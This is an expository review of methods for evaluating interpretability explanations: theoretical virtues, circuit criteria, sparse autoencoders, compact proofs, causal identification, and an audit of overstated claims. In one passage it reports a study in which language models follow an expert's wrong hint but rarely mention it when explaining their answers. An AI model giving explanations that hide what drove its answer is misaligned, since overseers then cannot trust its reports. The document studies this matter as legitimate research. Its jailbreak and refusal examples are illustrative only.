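The fourth tradition, the nomological, explains events by general laws. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, whereas "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" could only be true by coincidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability has too few laws and too many catalogues. They compare listing a model's features to naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact. They give no formula for this virtue, although they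 say they define every virtue mathematically.

The formulas they do give are hard to apply, because most interpretability results do not assign probabilities to observations. For example, a list of attention heads and their roles does not define P(x | E) until someone turns it into a predictive model.

### How four methods score

Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore use a written rubric to grade each method's treatment of each virtue as good, moderate or poor. They regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations. The table gives the main reasons for their grades.

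| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, which groups inputs or activations and lets a typical member stand for each group | Researchers can test its predictions and control its simplicity through the number of groups | It gives no causal mechanism and is usually inaccurate for a complex network |
| Sparse autoencoders | They balance accuracy against simplicity, and one dictionary explains many activations | Researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary, and some elements barely affect the network's behaviour |
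| Circuits | They describe causes and make predictions about interventions | Researchers study circuits one at a time and have few laws about which circuits will form |
| Compact proofs | They measure accuracy and simplicity directly, and generally need a causal explanation to work | Nobody knows how to get informative results for much larger models |

Circuit researchers already had their own criteria, which Wang and colleagues introduced with the Mary and John circuit. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F(·) is the average score on the task, which they measured by logit difference. C∖K is the circuit without a set of components K.

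- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K ⊆ C.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is some K ⊆ C∖{v} for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The minimality test includes the set K because heads can be redundant. Removing one name mover may change little while the others still perform its function, so researchers first remove the others and then check whether this one matters. Completeness is the hardest criterion to check because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample and search them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the three criteria conflict and that a circuit cannot always satisfy them all.

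### When a different measure of simplicity changes the answer

Researchers usually judge the simplicity of a sparse autoencoder by how few dictionary elements it uses for each input. This measure of parsimony ignores the size of the dictionary. In 2024, Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed instead judging sparse autoencoders by description length, the number of bits needed to specify the active elements and their strengths.

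A dictionary of 1,000 elements might need ten of them to reconstruct an activation, while a dictionary of a million needs eight. The large dictionary scores better on the usual measure, which counts the elements used. But picking out one element takes about 10 bits in the small dictionary and 20 in the large one, so naming all the elements used takes about 100 bits with the small dictionary and 160 with the large one. The small dictionary therefore scores better on description length, assuming the elements' strengths take about as many bits to record in both cases.

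This matters because larger dictionaries tend to split a feature into many narrower ones, and counting active elements gives researchers no reason to stop enlarging the dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that switching to description length avoided unwanted splitting, gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size, and ensured that the explanation was unique. A few sentences later they are more cautious, saying that the new measure provides "some guidance" against ever larger dictionaries, and that nobody yet knows how to make these explanations hard to vary or ensure that they pick out features that affect behaviour. Their caution seems right, since a shorter description is no evidence that the network uses the elements in it.

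### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Jason Gross and colleagues introduced compact proofs in 2024 to evaluate explanations from other methods. The idea is that anyone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input. Trying every input always gives the exact accuracy, but it requires no understanding and is impossible for a language model.

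Wu and colleagues applied the method to the network that combines reorderings. They wrote a program called a verifier, which takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a minimum accuracy. The minimum has to be valid even if the explanation is false. The verifier works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, it calculates how far the idealised network's score for the correct answer exceeds its score for any other answer.
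3. It calculates the most by which the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must get all of these right, so their share of all pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

If the idealised network's lead is 5 points and the real network could reduce it by at most 3, the real network must answer correctly. If the real network could reduce the lead by as much as 6, the verifier can't guarantee a correct answer for that pair, even if the network gives one.

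The explanation saves time in the second step. According to Wu and colleagues, the idealised network treats all pairs of inputs symmetrically, so the verifier can run it once and apply the result to all 14,400 pairs. A vague or mistaken explanation gives an idealised network far from the real one, which makes the guarantee much weaker. A good explanation therefore gives a high guarantee from a short calculation.

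Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Using their explanation, they could prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. The average guaranteed accuracy was 50.4%, because the verifier returned roughly 100% for about half the networks and zero for the rest. The failures revealed gaps in the researchers' understanding. When they inspected them, they found that many of the networks departed from the explanation, for instance because some of the pairs of vectors had no neuron. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%.

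The coset account gave a guarantee of zero for every network, but Wu and colleagues warn against treating this as decisive evidence against it. An informal explanation has to be translated into a verifier, and they acknowledge that some of the worst-case assumptions they made in doing so may have been too pessimistic. They also say that the account contains real observations and explains part of the networks' performance, which a score of zero doesn't reflect. A low guarantee may therefore only mean that nobody has found a good proof, although a high one is strong evidence for an explanation.

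### Do the virtues pick out the truth?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the virtues as signs of truth, so their framework depends on the claim that simple or unifying explanations are more likely to be true. They say they hope readers will agree, and cite Samuel Schindler's 2018 book *Theoretical Virtues in Science* for a detailed discussion. But even if simplicity is a good guide in physics, it may not be in a neural network. GPT-2 Small has backup name movers and heads that work against the correct answer, so the simplest account of its behaviour on the Mary and John sentences would be wrong.

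Chughtai and colleagues expected the algebra networks to learn the matrices with the fewest dimensions, but found that they often learned larger ones. Wu and colleagues later ranked the families of matrices by the size of the smallest set of vectors that each family shuffles, which determines how many neurons it needs. The ranking matched how often networks learned each family. This is some evidence that simplicity is a good guide, but researchers had to understand the mechanism before they knew what to count. That limits how useful simplicity is for choosing between explanations earlier.

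Ayonrinde and Jaburi have also both worked on methods that they judge favourably. Jaburi co-wrote Wu and colleagues' study, and compact proofs do best in the comparison. Ayonrinde co-invented the description-length approach that they present as a success. Their involvement doesn't make the grades wrong, and it means they know those methods in detail. But they say that the rubric makes their grades reproducible, and they don't report asking anyone else to use it. Several of its distinctions require judgement, such as whether a method "rigorously assesses" how hard its explanations are to vary or only "makes limited effort". Five independent researchers could grade the same four methods in an afternoon, and their level of agreement would show how reproducible the grades are.

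The comparison is also uneven, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, because compact proofs only evaluate explanations, while the other three methods also produce them. A rubric that rewards measuring accuracy and simplicity will favor a method designed to measure them. Because the grades go to methods, they cannot settle a dispute between two particular explanations, which was the problem the paper set out to solve. Wu and colleagues settled most of that dispute by examining the weights more closely and finding structure that both earlier teams had missed.

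Even if researchers agreed on the grades, they would still have to choose between an accurate explanation and a simpler one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that researchers with different goals can reasonably weigh the virtues differently, and that explanations that are worse on every virtue can be discarded. This is sensible, but it means giving up on a single ranking. Kuhn had argued similarly about his own list, saying that scientists who share the same values can still choose different theories.

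The hard-to-vary score weighs one bit of accuracy equally with one bit of complexity. But the total for accuracy grows with the number of observations, while the complexity of the explanation stays the same. With a million test sentences, a tiny improvement on each one would justify an enormously complex explanation. So researchers would have to agree on how much data to use before they could use the score to choose between explanations.

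### Ties

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper that proposes statistical standards for the field, partly accepts the virtues but objects that they don't always single out one explanation. Its example is a tiny network whose input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals X.

If a network has two interchangeable components, A and B, and a researcher sets either one to zero, the other still produces the right output. The circuits {A} and {B} are therefore both perfectly faithful, and they are equally small. Since swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, no measure of simplicity that treats them alike can favour one circuit over the other. Both circuits are also wrong as descriptions of the network, because each omits one of the two pathways the network uses.

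More experiments distinguish between the tied circuits. If a researcher forces A to be 1, the real network outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit {B} leaves out A, so it wrongly predicts an output of 0 when X is 0. The circuit {A} fails the matching test on B, and only {A, B} passes both tests.

Wang and colleagues' completeness test also rules out the small circuits, so the example is less damaging to the circuit criteria than it may seem. If a researcher removes A from the circuit {A}, nothing remains and the output is always 0, but removing A from the full network leaves B to produce the right answer. The circuit {A, B} passes all three tests, including minimality, because A matters once B is gone. The tie arises only for researchers who look for the smallest faithful circuit and skip completeness. Many of them have to skip at least part of that test in practice because they can't check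 millions of subsets. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also acknowledges that in larger networks, where backup pathways may depend on context, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. Other experiments have found many incompatible circuits that remain tied in real networks.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that explanations equally supported by the evidence need not be equally true, since the tiny network does have two pathways. This would defend their belief in a single true explanation, but they would also be conceding that researchers should often run another experiment before comparing virtues.

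### Later versions

Ayonrinde has since co-written a much narrower version of the framework, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026). It judges an explanation by two measures, faithfulness and complexity, instead of a dozen, and treats the search for a good explanation as an optimisation problem. Explanations of a network's parts, when combined, must agree with the behaviour of the whole. The paper also proposes restructuring a network into simpler parts without changing what it computes, and derives a condition under which a more compressed network is guaranteed to have a more concise explanation.

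*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 overview of the field, has a table of evaluation criteria closer to what experimenters already measure. The criteria include completeness, causal validity and stability, where stability means getting the same finding with different random seeds, settings or wordings of the input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define consistency as the absence of logical contradictions, but their rubric also covers whether repeated runs of a method agree. The overview's stability criterion is easier to use, because a researcher can rerun the method with ten seeds and report how often the same components appear.

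## What evidence does each kind of causal claim need?

Rerunning a method with ten seeds shows whether a finding is stable, but a stable finding can still be weaker than the sentence that reports it. A probe might predict a model's refusals every time without the model ever using the information that the probe reads. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) try to match claims to evidence with tools from causal inference, the study of how data and experiments can support conclusions about causes. They want interpretability researchers to state three things:

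- The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the study's question if the researchers could compute it.
- The intervention class is the set of changes to the network that they would have to make to estimate an effect.
- The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that remain indistinguishable given the evidence.

The importance of the name movers in the Mary and John circuit depends on which effect researchers measure. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish a component's total effect, which includes the responses of all later components, from its direct effect, which is measured with every other component held at its original value. The name movers have a large direct effect but a small total effect.

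### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Joshi and colleagues explain them using the example of a chat model that refuses some harmful requests.

At the level of association, researchers only observe. They record the model's internal representation h at some layer, note whether the model refuses (y = 1) or complies (y = 0), and test whether h helps predict refusal, meaning that p(y | h) ≠ p(y). If a probe succeeds, they can say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. For example, an earlier layer might encode that a request mentions weapons, and influence both h and the refusal by separate routes. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments on BERT, an older language model, in which Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between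 how accurately a probe could read a property and how much BERT relied on that property to predict words.

At the level of intervention, researchers replace h with a chosen value h̃ and compare p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary refusal rate. The "do" means the experimenter set the value. If the rate changes, they can say intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They can't yet say they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals).

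A counterfactual claim concerns something that has already happened. Suppose a jailbreak succeeded on prompt x₀, and researchers want to know which change to the activations would have made the model refuse. An answer supports a claim about that run, but extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions.

An average effect can hide changes on individual prompts that a safety team would want to know about. Say a model refuses 20 of 100 harmful requests, and 60 after an intervention. The intervention may have turned 40 harmful answers into refusals and changed nothing else. Or it may have turned 60 harmful answers into refusals while making the model comply with all 20 requests it used to refuse.

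### When several answers fit the evidence

Even evidence from the right level may fit more than one answer. An estimand is identifiable if the evidence and assumptions single out one value, up to differences that don't matter for the question. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings and weighing them doesn't distinguish them, so they stay in the same equivalence class until someone tests them with a magnet.

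Their argument about autoencoders applies this idea to the meaning of a dictionary element. An encoder r turns an activation into a list of strengths, and a decoder q rebuilds the activation from them. For any invertible transformation a, such as a rotation, a new autoencoder can apply a⁻¹ after r and then a before q. These two changes cancel, so the new autoencoder rebuilds every activation exactly as well as the old one, although its strengths are different.

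A dictionary with two elements might represent the activation (3, 4) as 3 units of "speech", along (1, 0), and 4 units of "music", along (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives a new dictionary in which the same activation has strengths of about 4.95 and 0.71. Both dictionaries reconstruct (3, 4) perfectly, but each element of the new one mixes speech and music. Researchers therefore can't use low reconstruction error to determine which dictionary the labels fit.

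Sparse autoencoders are also constrained to use few elements at a time, which can distinguish between dictionaries that reconstruct the data equally well. The activation (3, 0), which is pure speech, needs one element from the original dictionary and two from the rotated one, so sparsity favours the original if speech and music often occur separately. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) reviews results showing that a sparse dictionary can be unique, apart from the order and scale of its elements, when the data combine those elements in varied enough ways and the dictionary meets certain structural conditions. The rotation argument therefore shows that low reconstruction error isn't evidence that a dictionary's elements are meaningful, but it doesn't show that sparse autoencoders can never recover meaningful elements.

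Not every task needs a unique dictionary. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier needs only a representation that keeps the two groups linearly separable. Steering may need only the right group of directions, while editing a particular fact needs the individual elements. They want researchers to state the weakest form of identification that is enough for their purpose. They also argue that even researchers who judge a method by its success on useful tasks need to know whether that success will carry over to new inputs.

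### Three claims and the tests they still need

A team patches a set of components S, sees the behaviour change, and reports that S is the mechanism. Averaged over prompts, the experiment has shown that

E[p(y | do(h_S := h̃_S), x)] ≠ E[p(y | x)].

Joshi and colleagues say that this establishes sufficiency, since intervening on S is enough to shift the behaviour. "The mechanism" also implies that S is necessary and that nothing else could do the same job. For a particular prompt x₀, they define necessity as

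y_{h_S←0}(x₀) ≠ y(x₀),

meaning that the output would have been different with S set to zero.

They recommend closing the gap by patching in both directions, as Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda had proposed. In the Mary and John task, a researcher could run the model on a sentence with three unrelated names and insert S's activations from the original sentence. If the model now predicts "Mary", S is sufficient in that setting. The researcher could then insert S's activations from the three-name sentence into the original run. If the model no longer predicts "Mary", S is necessary there. To show that S is the only such circuit, the researcher would also have to rule out alternatives.

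The formula for sufficiency holds whenever patching changes the average output at all, which is a looser condition than the word suggests. It holds even when patching makes a correct answer wrong, though that result is better evidence of necessity than of sufficiency. The claim a patching experiment supports therefore depends on which run supplies the activations and which receives them.

In the next case, a team has a sparse autoencoder with low reconstruction error and elements whose labels predict when they are active, and it reports that it has recovered the model's concepts. This claim means that each element's strength tracks one concept, up to order and scale, but several different sets of elements can score about equally well on these measures. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with about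 131,000 elements on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders shared only 30% of their features.

Agreement on the dictionary would not be enough either. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, any encoder that uses all the elements has an equally accurate rival that sometimes uses different ones. A small example shows how this can happen. Let a dictionary contain d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2. The activation (2, 1) equals 2d₁ + d₂, but it also equals d₁ + √2d₃. Both descriptions are exact and use two elements. Nelson and colleagues show that the strengths become nearly unique if the dictionary roughly preserves lengths:

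(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

Here z is a list of strengths, Dz is the activation it produces, and δ is small. The condition must hold for every combination of the elements that appear in any two observed descriptions. It fails in the example because d₁ + d₂ − √2d₃ is zero, so a list of strengths with a squared length of 4 produces no activation.

Joshi and colleagues propose checking that the data vary the concepts independently. Some of them had already developed an autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts differing in several unknown concepts. If these differences vary enough, it provably recovers the concepts that changed, but it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. A simpler first test is to retrain the autoencoder and compare the results. As Nelson and colleagues point out, two runs that disagree can't both have recovered the true concepts.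 The runs could also agree because they share the same mistake.

In the last case, adding a direction v to the activations makes a model more likely to refuse, and the researchers conclude that the model has a refusal variable. They have shown control, because p(y | do(h := h + αv)) varies with the strength α. The claim about representation also requires v to match a variable that the model itself uses. If later layers read only the first of two coordinates, adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) have the same effect, so the researchers can't tell from the effect which direction the model uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem across two language models and five traits. Geometrically different vectors changed behaviour in the same way, even on varied prompts.

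Joshi and colleagues would test whether v works on other kinds of prompts, whether it affects only the intended concept, and whether it combines with other interventions as a causal model predicts. These tests would expose a direction that works through an unrelated shortcut. But (1, 5) would pass all of them if (1, 0) did, because the later layers treat the two identically. A researcher would also have to compare v with the network's activations when it refuses without intervention.

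### Causes that ablation misses

Removing a component to test whether it is necessary assumes that a cause makes a difference to its effect. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Aaron Mueller (2024) traces this assumption to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that an event E causally depends on C if E would occur with C and would not occur without it. Mueller argues that this test misses some causes in neural networks.

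In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock or without Billy's, so by this test neither rock broke it. The same problem could arise with two neurons if each one alone drives a third close to its maximum. Removing either of the two would change little, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would discard both. The tiny network in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, where A and B both copy the input, has this structure.

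Sometimes one cause is active while another is in reserve, as with the backup name movers. McGrath and colleagues studied such backups in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual-recall prompts. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late MLPs, which normally reduce the score of the top answer, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

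McGrath and colleagues describe this self-repair with a small formula. Let a component x copy an input u, and let the output be y = x + f(x, u), where f is zero when x equals u and is u otherwise. In the intact system, y = u + 0 = u. Ablating x by setting it to zero gives y = 0 + u = u. The total effect of the ablation is zero, even though x supplied the whole output in the intact system. A researcher relying on a necessity test would correctly conclude that the system can produce the answer without x, but would be wrong to infer that x played no part in how the intact system produced it.

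Mueller says that ordinary ablation would find the active component but not its backup. That holds only if the backup compensates partially, as it usually did in McGrath and colleagues' model. If the backup compensated fully, ablating one component at a time would find neither.

Mueller also objects that causal dependence does not always pass along a chain. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. But the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component can matter to an intermediate step but have little effect on the final answer, so researchers who keep only components that affect the answer may lose part of the explanation.

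Pythia 70M, a small language model, can continue numbered lists. An earlier circuit for this behaviour contained a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit explained what activated that feature. Mueller traced what activates the feature instead of what changes the model's answer, and found a chain from features that detect particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

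Mueller recommends keeping some of these local causes, testing components in combination, and using more varied data. Researchers should also activate a component where it is normally silent, not only remove it where it is active. In the bottle example, throwing only Suzy's rock would show that it can break the glass. Testing every combination is impossible in a large network, so Mueller suggests adding components to the set one at a time according to their effect, and developing better methods on toy networks with built-in redundancy.

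Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous redundant causes in a large language model. Components with similar functions often add to one another's effects, in which case removing one still makes a measurable difference. The evidence for backups is much stronger, and it alone makes a failed necessity test poor evidence that a component does nothing.

### Are counterfactuals easier to test in a network?

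Mueller nevertheless defends counterfactual methods because in neural networks "counterfactuals are easy to obtain", while Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Part of this disagreement is about what "counterfactual" means. Mueller uses the word for any activation that a component would not naturally have on a given input, whereas Joshi and colleagues use it for the highest level of Pearl's causal hierarchy.

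Pearl's method has three steps: inferring the background conditions from what happened (abduction), changing the chosen variable (action), and working out the result under the same conditions (prediction). Abduction is difficult in medicine. If a patient took a drug and recovered, nobody can rerun the same week without the drug, and doctors don't know everything else that affected the recovery.

A language model is much easier to rerun. Joshi and colleagues imagine one that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have produced if layer 5's activations had come from "The Colosseum is in". The researchers have the prompt, which is the background condition, so they can insert the other activations, run the remaining layers and see whether the answer becomes "Rome". *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that an ordinary feedforward network has no randomness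 of its own, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention always give the same output.

Joshi and colleagues object that patching lacks the structural causal model needed for abduction and prediction. The objection seems wrong for this question, because the network's code and weights are a structural causal model, and McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers know it down to the individual parameters. Joshi and colleagues' own definition of necessity requires only an ablation on one prompt. They also leave the question of when patching coincides with a counterfactual to future research, so their position is less settled than their abstract suggests.

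Causal claims are harder to support when a model samples its text randomly. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows that two systems can have the same average response to every intervention and still differ on individual cases. Suppose a model answers yes or no by tossing a coin, so that half its answers are yes both before and after an intervention. If heads always means yes, the intervention changes no answers. If heads means yes before the intervention and no afterwards, it changes all of them.

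Ravfogel and colleagues hold the randomness in sampling fixed so that they can compare a text with what the model would have written after an intervention. They describe sampling as adding a random number to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. From an existing text, they infer random numbers that could have produced it, then reuse them after the intervention. They found that interventions aimed at gender also altered unrelated completions. Researchers who generate the original text themselves can save the random numbers instead of inferring them, or study the scores before sampling.

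A more serious problem is that an intervention can put a network into a state it would never reach on its own. Imagine that a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found unnatural activations with three common intervention methods. Such activations are harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But they can also activate a normally dormant pathway, which may even produce the result the researchers expected. The rerun then correctly shows what the altered network does but misleads the researchers about how the network normally works.

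*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) proposes changing the input and passing it through the unmodified network, so that every internal state is one that some input can produce. But changing the input usually affects many components at once, which makes it harder to isolate one.

Counterfactuals about concepts remain the hardest to evaluate. To answer "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?", researchers must first establish which activations correspond to recognising harm, which is the identification problem again. Predicting what will happen on other prompts is a separate problem, because rerunning a network can answer a question about one prompt without showing whether the answer holds for others. The paper's abstract defines a counterfactual as the output for the same prompt under a different intervention, but another version of the abstract on ICML's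 website describes counterfactuals as "predictions of behaviour on unseen examples".

### An audit of fifty papers

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often interpretability papers make claims stronger than their evidence. They chose 50 papers from 2021 to 2026, without a formal sampling scheme. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, extracted 186 claims from the papers and gave each one two scores from 1 to 3. One score was for the method, with probing at 1 and patching at 2. The other was for the wording, with "correlates with" at 1, "mediates" at 2 and "encodes" at 3. A claim had a gap if its wording scored higher than its method.

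They could calculate a gap for 185 claims:

| Difference between wording and method | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | 86 | 46.5% |
| One level | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two levels | 23 | 12.4% |

Of the claims, 53.5% had a gap, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so a lack of space does not explain the gaps. Papers on finding circuits had an average rate of 64%, compared with 35% for applied work.

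The result depends heavily on how the annotator reads a few words. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gaps came only from conventional verbs or from "the" in phrases like "the circuit", the overall rate fell to 47.0%. They also had seven language models rescore all the claims with a fixed prompt, and the rates ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, a wider range than the confidence interval. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 41.9% of the claims this time. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to the human oversight and repeated refinement in the original procedure.

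The models' agreement on the strength of the wording was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This was below the threshold of 0.6 set in advance. Agreement on the methods was higher, at 0.66. Even high agreement would not have shown that the models were right, because they may have learned similar habits from similar training data. Human checks of 43 claims from 12 papers found 84% of the entries free of errors, but most of the errors concerned where a claim appeared in the paper. The checks therefore provide little evidence about whether "encodes" makes a counterfactual claim.

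The scoring rules also ignore hedges, so "may encode" counts the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues chose this rule to measure what a hurried reader might take away, and they warn against treating the results as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable. Their audit supports the conclusion that interpretability papers often use wording that permits a stronger reading than the method justifies. It doesn't establish that half of all claims are worded this way, or that the authors meant the stronger reading. A panel of interpretability researchers could score the same sentences and report what they take each verb to mean.

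More seriously, the scoring mixes different kinds of overstatement. Joshi and colleagues score "the circuit" as a counterfactual claim because the phrase implies uniqueness. Yet elsewhere in the paper, they say that claiming a circuit is the only one after finding just one is a failure of identification and has nothing to do with levels. Rerunning the network on individual prompts would supply counterfactual evidence without showing that the circuit is unique.

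The paper ends with a checklist on which researchers state their estimand, the levels of their method and claim, the alternatives they have not ruled out, and the limits of their result. The checklist conflicts with the audit on two points. "X encodes Y" is a claim of association in the checklist but a counterfactual claim in the audit, and interchange interventions count as counterfactual evidence in the checklist but as ordinary interventions in the audit. A researcher who trains a probe and writes that the model encodes a property would therefore pass the checklist's comparison of levels but have a two-level gap in the audit.

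## Should papers have to state the assumptions behind their causal claims?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (May 2026) propose that anyone who makes a causal claim should state its identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to support the claim. Their rule depends less on how people read verbs such as "encodes" than Joshi and colleagues' standard does.

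They take the idea from econometrics, the statistical study of economic data. Suppose economists find that people who took a training course earn more than people who did not. The course may have raised their pay, or more ambitious people may have signed up. To claim that the course had an effect, the economists might assume that people of the same age, education and previous pay would have earned the same on average without it. They would also have to assume that one person's training doesn't affect another person's pay, which is false if the trainees take jobs that others would have got. If the economists state these assumptions, a reader who doubts the result can challenge them directly.

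Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to state their assumptions, as economists do, without adopting economists' methods. They concede that the habit did not end disputes in econometrics, and they give no evidence that it made the findings more reliable. The comparison is also imperfect, because economists often can't control who takes a course, whereas interpretability researchers choose exactly which runs to change but have difficulty knowing what else the change did.

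### A high score for the wrong cause

Lin and Liu's slogan is "Validation is not identification." A validation score, such as faithfulness, measures what happened when researchers intervened, but identification requires a reason why the result supports one mechanism rather than another. When a paper offers the score in place of that reason, Lin and Liu call it "validation metric substitution."

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gives a clear example of the difference. Language models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models rarely mentioned the hint when they explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether they still used it internally while explaining.

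In the strongest case, a direction in one model's activations predicted which option the hint had named with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Intervening along this direction also affected the explanation more than intervening along a comparable random direction. Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction by the same procedure but with scrambled labels, so that it could not encode which option the hint had named. This direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on what the first direction supposedly represented. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiment did not establish that the model causally used the hint, though it also did not show that the model ignored it.

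### What each method assumes

Lin and Liu list the main assumptions behind four kinds of method and explain why the usual scores do not test them.

| Method | Assumptions | Why the usual score is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The circuit includes every causal pathway (circuit completeness); patching does not wake dormant circuits (pathway exclusivity); the metric captures the behaviour of interest (metric sufficiency) | A change in logit difference can come through a dormant or parallel pathway |
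| Sparse autoencoders | The dictionary recovers the network's own features, not a rotation of them; features do not split into simpler ones; each stands for one concept; together they cover everything causally relevant | Steering can show that a feature affects behaviour, but not that the dictionary is the right one |
| Causal abstraction | The match between the network and the simple model survives intervention; the search for a match finds real ones, not statistical accidents | The search may learn a spurious match that still scores well |
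| Probing with ablation | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace; ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects that concept | If ablation changes nothing, the concept may be spread across the network |

The list is useful, but it mixes assumptions with conclusions. Sparse autoencoder studies, for example, usually try to find out whether each dictionary element stands for one concept. Circuit completeness is necessary for the claim that 26 heads are the whole mechanism, but not for the claim that one of them affects the answer. Researchers therefore have to choose the assumptions that fit their claim and can't just copy the row for their method.

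The list also has no separate entry for the assumption that an intervention leaves the network in a realistic state. Grant and colleagues call this assumption "often untested" and note that some patching experiments multiply feature values by up to 15.

Other researchers had already written down some of these conditions. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) has a section on the assumptions of causal probing, in which researchers find a property with a probe and then intervene on it. It warns that a more powerful intervention may remove more of the property but also damage other information. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues measured this trade-off by scoring interventions on completeness and selectivity and taking the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. An intervention that scores 0.9 on completeness but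 0.3 on selectivity gets 0.45. No method they tested was reliable in every layer. For sparse autoencoders, Patrick Leask and colleagues tested the first two assumptions by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

### A direction the network does not use

Lin and Liu's main example of an unstated assumption that failed comes from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023; later published at ICLR 2024). The paper examines subspace patching, which replaces a network's activations along a chosen direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers often find the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for the direction whose patching best produces the answers they expect. The failed assumption is that the network normally uses whatever direction the search finds.

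Makelov and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a tiny network. It turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second activation plus the third, so the output always equals x. The first activation never affects the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero, so the third alone determines the output.

A researcher can run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5. Patching the third activation gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But patching along the direction that combines the first two activations equally also gives an output of 5. The first activation differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch splits this difference equally between the first and second activations. This gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A researcher who checked only the output would think this direction carried the input, although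 the network never uses it that way.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same problem in the Mary and John task. Some heads in GPT-2 Small pass on the position of the repeated name, and the name movers read it. Between them lies the layer-8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues searched there and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name and how often it flipped the answer:

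| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
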